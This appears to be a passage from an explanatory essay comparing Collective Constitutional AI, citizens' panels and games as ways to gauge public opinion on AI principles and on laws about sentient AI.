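For Collective Constitutional AI, a compromise between a panel and a poll, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 US adults in 2023 what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. The public constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one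 trained on the staff's version and had similar abilities.

| | Information | Reasons | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game choices | Whatever the story supplies | Usually none | Anyone who buys or finds the game |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Little beyond other people's statements | Short statements, without discussion | About 1,000 adults chosen to resemble the US public |
| Citizens' panel | Briefings and questions to experts | Discussion and written recommendations | Often about 100 people, selected partly at random |

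A small random panel can be more accurate than a much larger group of self-selected players. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, while the overall result from the 1.5 million self-selected players in the earlier example was 13 points off. Real panels are not truly random, because most people decline the invitation and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject. Members can also defer to a confident speaker or a one-sided expert, so the choice of witnesses matters as much as the choice of members.

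Collective Constitutional AI avoids some of the problems of a forced choice because participants could pass on a statement or write their own. But most people have thought little about machine sentience, and voting on strangers' one-line statements doesn't teach them much about it. If several hundred participants agreed that "AI should not be mistreated", some might agree because they think AI can suffer, and others because they think rudeness is a bad habit.

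A panel's conclusions also stop being typical of the public once its members learn things the public hasn't. A government that wants to know whether people will obey a new rule next year should use a representative survey. A panel is better for finding out what people might accept after hearing the arguments. Neither method can represent the machines, although a panel could appoint someone to argue their case.

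A game could be useful in such a process. Organisers could recruit 400 people, brief them all on the evidence, and have half of them play a scene with a frightened android before everyone votes on a law against cruelty to sentient AI. If 60% of the players and 45% of the others supported the law, the difference would be larger than chance would normally produce, and the organisers could conclude that the scene had influenced votes. Participants could then discuss whether the scene had helped players understand what a sentient machine might suffer or had only made them fond of one character.
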